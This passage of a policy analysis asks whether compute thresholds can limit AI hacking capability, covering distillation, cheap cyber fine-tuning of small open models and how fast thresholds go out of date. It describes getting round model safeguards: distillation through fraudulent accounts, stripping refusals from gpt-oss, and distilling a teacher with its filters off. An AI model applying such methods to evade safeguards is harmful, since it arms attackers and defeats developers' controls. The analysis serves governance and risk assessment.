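The Joint Research Centre's study, which is not the Commission's position, would count a teacher's forward passes when they supply probabilities to the student, but not when they produce text that could also train other models. This distinction is weak because a developer can also store a teacher's probabilities and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. The study's practical objection to counting text is stronger. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. A developer who buys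 answers through an interface doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, so it can't calculate how much compute was used to produce them. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a dataset contains a model's writing, let alone which model wrote it.

In the copy of California's SB 53 kept by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. If a company fine-tuned an open-weight model on a closed model's answers, the natural reading is that the compute total would include the open-weight model's original training but not the closed model's. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition, it must consider under the act whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which weighs against counting the teacher's training compute.

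New York briefly tried another approach. Its RAISE Act originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The definition covered learning from a teacher's output as well as from the teacher itself. This rule didn't require adding up FLOP, but the student in the example might still have fallen below the threshold. The Joint Research Centre's study equates 10²⁵ FLOP with roughly $7 million, so the student's own training would cost about $3.5 million, or $4.2 million with the generated text if the developer keeps all of it. The legislature has since dropped the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

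Epoch AI argues that the usual totals of training compute omit more than the compute spent on teacher models. Developers train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the European guidelines also exclude that compute. Developers also use models to sort and improve training data. Moonshot used them to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI's own estimates have the same gap, because they count pre-training and post-training but exclude synthetic data generation.

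### The distillation disputes of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. It describes distillation itself as legitimate and widely used, including by leading developers to make smaller versions of their own models.

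AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a news summary of the post, attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought coding and agentic work, while DeepSeek mainly sought examples of reasoning.

The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' output, according to Just Security. Later in the year, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Fable, another Anthropic model. The Decoder reports that he also accused the company of having had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. If Moonshot relied on Fable,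 counting only K3's own compute understates what went into the model, but if Moonshot had the chips, K3 may owe more to the company's own computing than outsiders assume.

All these claims come from American competitors or the American government, and the accused developers are not known to have replied in detail. Anthropic can presumably see which accounts sent which prompts, but not what the recipients did with the answers.

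Even if the volumes are right, the exchanges took little compute. Suppose they averaged 10,000 tokens each (a guess, since a long coding session can be many times that). All 16 million would total 160 billion tokens, and a teacher the size of the one in the example would need about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to process them. That is 3 percent of the compute used to train the example student. A rule that counted the compute spent generating text would therefore add little to a student's total, even for the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has described. If those exchanges made the Chinese models much stronger, they did so because of what the teacher had already learned, and a rule would capture that only if it added the teacher's training compute.

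### Whether hacking skill passes to the student

A small amount of teacher text can greatly improve a model in at least one narrow field. The Joint Research Centre's study cites an experiment on grade-school arithmetic problems in which fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the model's original training compute. The study adds that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones when a task draws on several fields. Recognizing a familiar kind of flaw in code is perhaps more like the arithmetic problems, while carrying an attack through an unfamiliar network is more like the tasks that small models handle less well.

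DeepSeek used distillation to give V4-Pro coding and agentic skills, so it evidently believes that distillation can transfer both. But DeepSeek had full access to its own teacher models. An outsider who distills a closed American model gets only the answers that the owner allows, and the owners try to block requests for help with cyberattacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation from Claude could explain why Kimi K3 is close to the leading models on general benchmarks but never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced offensive requests, so if Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have included plenty of general knowledge and programming but very little exploit development. The British and American institutes tested the American models with those filters switched off, so they measured skills that a customer could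 hardly have copied.

This is a hypothesis that the outlet doesn't test, and the evidence fits other explanations just as well. Moonshot may have done little reinforcement learning on exploits, or K3 may be weaker at long, difficult tasks in general. Irregular found that K3 has trouble keeping a long operation on course, which suggests general weakness, because the filters presumably don't stop Claude from showing persistence on ordinary programming jobs.

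An easy first check would be to compare K3 with the leading models on pairs of equally hard tasks, where Claude's filters block one type of task and allow the other. For example, exploiting a memory error could be paired with repairing one. If K3 fell behind only on the blocked tasks, the hypothesis would be much more plausible.

A proper test would give several copies of one base model the same amount of further training. One copy would learn from a teacher with its filters on, another from the same teacher with them off, and a third from human-written security material with no teacher. All would then take the same exploit tests and attack the same cyber range. Repeating this with students of different sizes would show whether the skill passes only to those above a certain size. Developers already use teachers to make small security models such as OpenAegis, but without such controls it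 is hard to say how much the teacher contributed.

Only a developer, or a government institute working with one, could run the test with one of the strongest closed models as the teacher, and it would have to guard the student models carefully. Outside researchers could run a weaker version with K3 as the teacher. The institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development or attacks on networks, so anyone with enough chips to run K3 can get its answers on both.

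### Ceilings before and after the first strong teacher

Suppose that a strong student always needs a strong teacher, and that training the teacher takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would then prevent both, even if the student's count left out the teacher's compute, because nobody could lawfully train the teacher. In this case distillation is not an objection to a ceiling, provided the ceiling takes effect before anyone has trained a strong enough teacher.

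The assumption may well be false for hacking, though. When results can be checked automatically, a model can learn from its own rare successes and then generate better examples for the next round. A developer could also copy DeepSeek's method, training ten specialist models just below the ceiling and distilling them into one student. Each run would be lawful, but together they would use about ten times the compute permitted for one run. A ceiling would give developers a strong reason to try this, although nobody knows whether the student could match a model trained in a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

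A ceiling on new training doesn't remove a strong teacher that already exists, so it matters who can use that teacher. The owner of a closed model can refuse requests, check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts, though Anthropic reports having faced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These controls don't restrict the owner, which can distill the unfiltered model at any time. Under an agreement between states, a government whose companies own such a teacher would therefore keep an advantage despite a compute limit.

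The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty addresses this better than most proposals do, because it limits the further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. But a model with 50 billion active parameters could train on about 330 billion tokens of a teacher model's output before reaching that limit, which is twice the estimate above for all the exchanges that Anthropic alleges.

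Open weights would remove the remaining controls. Anyone with enough chips could run the teacher privately, record its full output probabilities and fine-tune away its refusals, and the teacher's developer could not stop them by closing their accounts. K3's weights are already open, but it is a poor teacher of exploit development, and its students would probably need other training to get far beyond it. An open-weight model as good at exploits as the best closed ones would be a much more serious problem, because a developer could train a student on its answers with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who checked the training records would find nothing unlawful if the ceiling were above that figure.

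## Specialised cyber training of small models

When a developer downloads an open-weight model, someone else has already supplied nearly all the compute used to train it. Making it better at hacking requires only further training, which can use a tiny fraction of the original compute and so would barely change the total measured against a training-compute threshold. How much this matters depends on how far the extra training improves the model. So far it has produced large gains on short tasks that a computer can mark, but less improvement in building exploits or attacking a network.

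### Practice that a computer can mark

Deciding which attempts deserve a reward is often the hard part of reinforcement learning, but in hacking a program can frequently make that decision. In capture-the-flag competitions, the organizers hide a string of text (the flag), and a program only has to check whether the contestant found it. When the task is to trigger a software flaw, a program can run the model's input and check whether the software crashes in the right way.

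*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training in which the model gets a program and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, a public project for testing open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practice on, more than are available for any other kind of security task. The checker has to accept only inputs that trigger the described flaw, because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways and a model rewarded for any crash would learn to find the easiest one.

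Long attacks give a much weaker signal. Xiaomi's model tries each task 16 times, and in the basic form of the method the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

Training makes behavior with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward and every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack that ends at the first failed step, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time succeeds in about 3 percent of attempts. At that rate, 43 percent of its 16-attempt groups contain at least one success. At 80 percent per step, only about one group in 80 does, so the weaker model gets far less from the training even though it needs it more.

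*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in agents that learn network attacks by reinforcement learning alone. Developers can give partial credit for intermediate steps, but a model may then learn to collect that credit without getting any further.

### Large gains on short tasks

The cheapest of the published experiments, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used no reinforcement learning. The team collected 6,188 write-ups in which contestants explained how they had solved capture-the-flag challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 then played a contestant, and another simulated the terminal that answered its commands. The team kept transcripts in which the contestant recovered the flag, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 9,464 of them. They tested the models on 323 other challenges,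 from high-school to professional level.

Zhuo and colleagues don't report the training compute, but it has a low upper bound. No transcript was longer than 32,768 tokens, and the models went through the set twice. For the model with 14 billion parameters:

9,464 × 32,768 × 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁸ tokens

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (6.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

To express this as a share of the original pre-training, it is enough to compare the token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in both. If Alibaba used 30 trillion tokens, as Xiaomi did for its largest model, the share is 0.002 percent. (The sum leaves out the compute DeepSeek-V3 used to write the transcripts.)

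In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a much larger base model, Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. They trained it on successful transcripts from a teacher model, GLM-5.2, using 256 chips for an unstated period. They then tested the resulting model, OpenAegis, on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, and allowed it an hour for each flaw.

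The size of the OpenAegis training set is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate the compute used for fine-tuning. Each billion tokens would take about 10²⁰ FLOP on a model of this size. Even 77 billion tokens, which would be a lot for this kind of fine-tuning, would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.25% of the compute needed for pre-training on 30 trillion tokens.

Xiaomi fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 77 billion tokens of output from its own larger models. About 11 billion of those tokens concerned cybersecurity. It then applied reinforcement learning on roughly a thousand reproduction tasks. The table assumes a single pass through the fine-tuning data, and the shares assume 30 trillion tokens of pre-training.

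| Base model | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | At most 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | 323 capture-the-flag challenges | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | At most 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | The same | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | At most 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% | The same | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 (17B active) | Unknown | Unknown | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
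| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.3% | Xiaomi's own reproduction test | 5.7 | 31.3 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | Not reported | Unknown | The same | 31.3 | 47.0 |

These improvements are large for what the training cost. OpenAegis scored higher than its teacher model (43.3 percent) and Kimi K2.7 (51.7 percent), both of which have about twice as many active parameters. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in *Cyber-Zero* also did better than the models they were fine-tuned from, with either one or five attempts per challenge. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 9.6 percent of the university-level challenges within two attempts, compared with 3.0 percent before fine-tuning.

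The tests somewhat overstate the gains from training. Xiaomi's test tasks come from the same distribution as its training tasks. OpenAegis was trained with the scaffold's method of condensing long transcripts, which its competitors presumably had not encountered before the test. The *Cyber-Zero* models made their smallest relative gains on the easiest challenges, but their scores on the hard ones stayed low. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model still failed nine out of ten university-level challenges.

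*Cyber-Zero* fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same transcripts. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 32-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, so 0.002 percent more compute raised the score about as much as a fourfold increase in parameters. But the 32-billion model also improved with fine-tuning, and its lead over the 8-billion model grew from 8.7 points to 10.2.

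Narrow training can also make a model worse at tasks outside its field. The same team tested a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialized for software engineering. It solved none of the 323 challenges and often failed to follow the instructions. After the cyber training, it solved 16.7 percent.

### Why OpenAI's attempt failed

OpenAI got a very different result in 2025 when it tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b and trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a terminal and a web browser. They then tested it on five cyber ranges, four of which they rated easy. Without hints, it scored 0 percent, the same as before the training. On professional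 capture-the-flag challenges, it improved slightly, within the margin of error.

The compute used here is also unpublished. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker able to spend at least a million dollars on compute. At the Joint Research Centre's rate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, a million dollars buys 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of the rough estimate for gpt-oss-120b's total training compute. The actual run, on 264 challenges, may well have used much less.

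Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on long-running commands, mishandled its tools, overlooked hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent tasks, so training on a few hundred puzzles added little. The small Qwen3 models started from a lower level, and they probably learned as much from the *Cyber-Zero* transcripts about working through a problem with a terminal as about hacking.

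The training also contained no cyber ranges and no examples of unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, including fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a stronger model, but none raised the score by more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded source code, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would tend to attract attention.

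Open-weight models are no longer limited to a score of zero on cyber ranges. In 2026 Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step range in one attempt out of ten, and GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 comparison, had also scored zero without hints on OpenAI's ranges, which were different and mostly simpler. So a zero on a range in 2025 was normal, and it is weak evidence of what specialised training can do for a newer base model.

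But K3 has 104 billion active parameters, twenty times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and its result comes at least as much from general training as from practice in hacking. Neither *Cyber-Zero* nor *CyberFactory* tested its models on a cyber range. The finding that practice on puzzles doesn't enable a small model to get through a network therefore still stands, although it rests on one experiment with a base model more than a year old. Repeating the experiment with a 2026 model of similar size would be very useful, because base models have since improved at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked.

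### The first reasoning training was the cheapest

The contrast between these experiments fits what happened when developers first trained models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024 and probably built on GPT-4o. The reasoning training likely took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

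Epoch AI believes spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports this. With the average slope for Meta's Llama models, 10 percent more compute adds 0.168 × ln(1.1), or 0.016, to a model's capability. Better methods and data added that much every three weeks.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 was built on, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent.

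Returns like these depend on a strong base model that has not yet had the training, and they don't continue at the same rate. In 2025 developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, and Reflection may have used three quarters as much compute on reinforcement learning for Beam as on pre-training. A model downloaded today already has most of the gains in general reasoning that take little compute to achieve.

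Hacking may be an exception, because many developers have done little to train their models for it. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 0.0 on the company's full reproduction test, while its successor scored 80.2. The successor also had better general training, but such a large jump suggests the older model had received little training in the skill.

### From triggering a flaw to exploiting it

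Xiaomi's two new models are the best available test of whether specialized training closes the gap between small and large. The company trained both in the same way at about the same time. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 15 billion active parameters and 48 trillion pre-training tokens, for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion and 30 trillion, for about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Xiaomi reports these scores, in percent:

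| Test | Flash | Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, with Xiaomi's corrections | 95.1 | 94.0 | No score | No score |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws) | 47.5 | 66.3 | No score | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an exploit) | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (working exploits) | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 |

On CyberGym, which is closest to the training tasks, Flash does as well as Pro. Flash falls further behind the more a test requires using a flaw rather than just triggering it. Pro scores nearly twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. The two models' CyberGym scores are not comparable with OpenAegis's 58.1 percent, because Xiaomi changed the test after finding that its checks sometimes rejected correct answers and that some of its descriptions were wrong.

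This is some of the better evidence for training compute as a measure, since the two models share a developer, a date and a method, and the one with 1.8 times the compute is clearly better at exploits. However, it is only one pair. The comparison also suggests that tests of reproduction alone would mislead negotiators, because a specialized model can look equal on them to a model far more capable of attack.

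Specialized training therefore seems to let small models match larger ones on the task they are trained for, but not in exploit development. The companies with the largest models can give those models the same training, and the *Cyber-Zero* results suggest that a larger model gains at least as much from it.

But an attacker doesn't need to match the best model. Pro scored 47.9 percent on ExploitBench, higher than the 41 percent that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. Xiaomi tested Pro itself, perhaps with a more favorable setup, so the ranking is uncertain. If it holds, a model pre-trained with less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has overtaken a recent leading closed model at one of the more dangerous skills.

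The cyber part of Pro's reinforcement learning was cheap. The whole run cost $2.6 million, and 4 percent of the tasks concerned cybersecurity, so their share was about $100,000 if they cost as much as the others. At the Joint Research Centre's rate, that would buy 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2 percent of the pre-training compute. Counting tokens gives a much lower estimate. Xiaomi's timeline shows 30 training steps of about 3 billion tokens each, and 4 percent of those tokens would take roughly 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.01 percent of the pre-training compute. The estimates may differ so much because chips often sit partly idle in reinforcement learning, or because the run was longer than the timeline. The other 96 percent of the tasks were mostly programming, and the skills Pro learned from them presumably also help it build exploits.

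Scaffolds raise performance without any training, so measures of training compute don't capture their effect. OpenAegis reproduced 58.1 percent of the CyberGym flaws when its scaffold condensed a long transcript into notes, but only 45.6 percent when the scaffold truncated it. Yang and colleagues also gave GLM-5.2 a written procedure for analyzing flaws, and it scored 46.5 percent with 15 minutes per flaw, up from 43.3 percent with an hour and no procedure. AISLE's scaffold helped small models find the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file. But when OpenAI had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best, its scores barely improved.

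### When a modified model becomes a new one

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. If the original model's training compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

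The rule exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it also exempts the cyber training described here. Assuming 30 trillion pre-training tokens, the *Cyber-Zero* fine-tuning used about one sixteen-thousandth of the compute that would trigger the rule. Even the attacker with a million dollars in OpenAI's study would fall short, because that buys about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the threshold for gpt-oss-120b is 1.7 × 10²⁴, a third of its estimated training compute.

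California's law adds later fine-tuning to a model's original training compute, which makes no practical difference when the addition is a small fraction of one percent. The MIRI draft is stricter because it separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. It would still allow Xiaomi's fine-tuning of the 9-billion-parameter model, since the limit is more than twenty times the compute Xiaomi used.

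A limit low enough to cover such training would be very hard to enforce. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored could repeat Xiaomi's fine-tuning in about three days, and the *Cyber-Zero* training of the 14-billion-parameter model in less than an hour.

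## How soon a fixed threshold would go out of date

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two ways. Better training methods can let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, so that it misses the models negotiators meant to cover. Training runs can also grow until so many ordinary models exceed the threshold that exceeding it is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Both can happen at the same time, and no single change to the threshold would correct both. Lowering it would cover more dangerous models, but also more ordinary ones.

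### Dangerous models below the threshold

The time until dangerous models fit under a threshold follows from the formula for falling compute requirements, C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ, where C₀ is now the training compute of the first dangerous model and r is still the yearly factor of decline. If T is the threshold, it fails when C₀ / rᵗ = T. Rearranging gives rᵗ = C₀ / T, and taking logarithms gives the lifetime in years:

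t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(r)

The table applies this to four rates from the range that researchers have published for general capability. (Nobody has measured r for hacking, and it may be lower for small runs than for large ones.)

| r per year | Lifetime if the first dangerous model took 10 times the threshold | Lifetime if it took 50 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 43 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 26 months |
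| 16 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 11 months |

Margins of this size are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. That is 15 times the European threshold and 150 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

Lowering the threshold makes it last only a little longer, because the time it lasts grows with the logarithm of the margin. Each tenfold cut adds the number of months in the middle column. For a threshold to last five years, the margin has to be r⁵, which is 243 if r is 3 and about a million if r is 16. If the first dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a margin of a million would put the threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in a little over a day.

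The threshold's lifetime is counted from when the first model reaches the capability, and an agreement takes effect some time after that. MIRI assumed a delay of one to two years when it chose its ceiling. With a one-year delay, the threshold is already out of date by the time the agreement takes effect in three of the table's eight cases. With a two-year delay, it is still current in only three cases, lasting another 19 months for r = 3 with the larger margin and 2 months or less in the other two.

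An agreement may take longer than two years to come into force. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement on AI and will put it at the top of the G20 agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests took sixteen years to be ratified. Over that period, even an r of 3 would reduce the compute needed for a capability more than 40-million-fold.

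Negotiators could avoid this loss by choosing a capability that no model has yet reached, since the threshold's lifetime starts only when a model first reaches that capability. But they would have to guess C₀, and a tenfold error in that guess would change the lifetime as much as a tenfold change in the threshold would.

### Why the open-weight lag does not give r

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models looks like a direct measurement of how quickly followers catch up at hacking. The open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 trailed the closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. But a lag is a length of time. To turn it into a rate, one also needs the training compute of both models:

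r = (compute of the earlier model / compute of the later model)^(12 / lag in months)

With a lag of five months, r is 1 if both models used the same amount of compute, about 14 if the later model used a third as much as the earlier one, and about 250 if it used a tenth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks. If Opus 4.5 took as much compute as Epoch AI's speculative figure for Opus 4, r would be about 700, which is hard to believe. More likely, Opus 4.5 took less compute than that, or part of V4-Pro's skill came from distillation, which shortens the lag without making training itself more efficient.

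Negotiators can still use the lag as evidence of how long a threshold lasted in one case. Opus 4.5 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and five months after its release, a model with just under 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training could do the same narrow tasks. On the longer attack in AISI's cyber range, V4-Pro was still behind after seven months, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have lasted longer as a limit on that skill.

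AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos, had not caught up with the leading closed models.

### How quickly new capabilities arrive

If negotiators settle on one dangerous capability, the leading models may be well past it before the agreement takes effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, expressed as the time a person would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of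 a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar result using tasks it calibrated with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the firm's estimate of the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. By Lyptus's measure, the best models of February 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

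These doubling times can't stand in for r in the lifetime formula, because they measure what the leading models can do with all the compute their developers choose to use. They do help interpret the open-weight lag. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model five months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can. If the lag stays constant, the length of the tasks open-weight models can handle will also double every 4.7 months, and steadily more capable models will fall below a threshold that covers only the leaders.

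The newest evidence comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

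The attack was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network's automated protection. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers intended.

Suppose negotiators decided that a model able to do this was too dangerous. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. If it used 50 times the threshold, then counting from that release, other developers could match the model while staying below the threshold by August 2027 if r is 60, by February 2028 if r is 16, or by the spring of 2030 if r is 3. An agreement that took effect at the end of 2028 would be too late in the first two cases.

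### Too many models above the threshold

It is easier to forecast how many models will exceed a threshold than to count how many exceed it now. The two main forecasts date from the spring of 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They divided the projected total among models of different sizes as it had been divided in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run.

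| Forecast | Threshold | Models above it | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 (103 to 306) | End of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 (45 to 148) | End of 2028 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 (10 to 80) | Start of 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 235 (61 to 528) | 2030 |

(Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.)

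The number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year because of how developers have divided their compute. They have used about ten times as much compute in total on models ten times as large, so each tenfold range of size has held roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, models fill new ranges above the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the number of new models above the threshold would therefore be about nine higher each year than the year before. Both forecasts count base models but not the variants that other companies make from them.

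The forecasts are hard to check because developers have become secretive. Epoch AI's list of known models, which runs to the middle of 2025, has 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI rates its estimate as high-precision for nine of the 33. For many of the rest, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute. So nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models are above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, though an agreement that required developers to declare them would settle the number.

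Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. For a threshold that triggers testing, even 306 models over several years looks manageable for a testing institute. A run on AISI's range with Opus 4.5 costs about $85, so computing costs are no obstacle. The time of the experts who build ranges and read the results is scarcer. With a ceiling, however, every model in the forecast would add to the pressure to raise it.

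The forecasts also can't show how many of these models would be harmless. If hacking ability keeps spreading as it did in 2026, a good share of the models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 may be able to attack a company network, in which case the threshold would cover many models because many are dangerous.

### Whether limits on compute would slow better methods

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that the lifetimes in the table depend on research continuing as before. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so an agreement that limited compute might slow the progress that undermines the ceiling.

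Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the hardware. He concluded that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips.

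Some of the most important ideas took very little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could repeat them in about 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be verified without a full training run.

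Barnett counted only published experiments, so researchers actually used more compute than he estimated, including on failed attempts and later checks at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have been more careful with it. He also left out post-training and anything closed companies have not disclosed. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

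The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most past gains appear mainly in large runs can be reconciled with Barnett's study, because Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributed. A strict cap would have allowed the invention of the Transformer and probably delayed the discovery of a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, but it would have kept developers from getting the full benefit of either.

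On this evidence, a ceiling would probably reduce r without bringing it close to 1. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that to hold back AI for more than a few months, governments would need restrictions on research like those proposed by his employer, MIRI. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, he expects that without them the threshold would have to keep falling. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would achieve nothing. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery.

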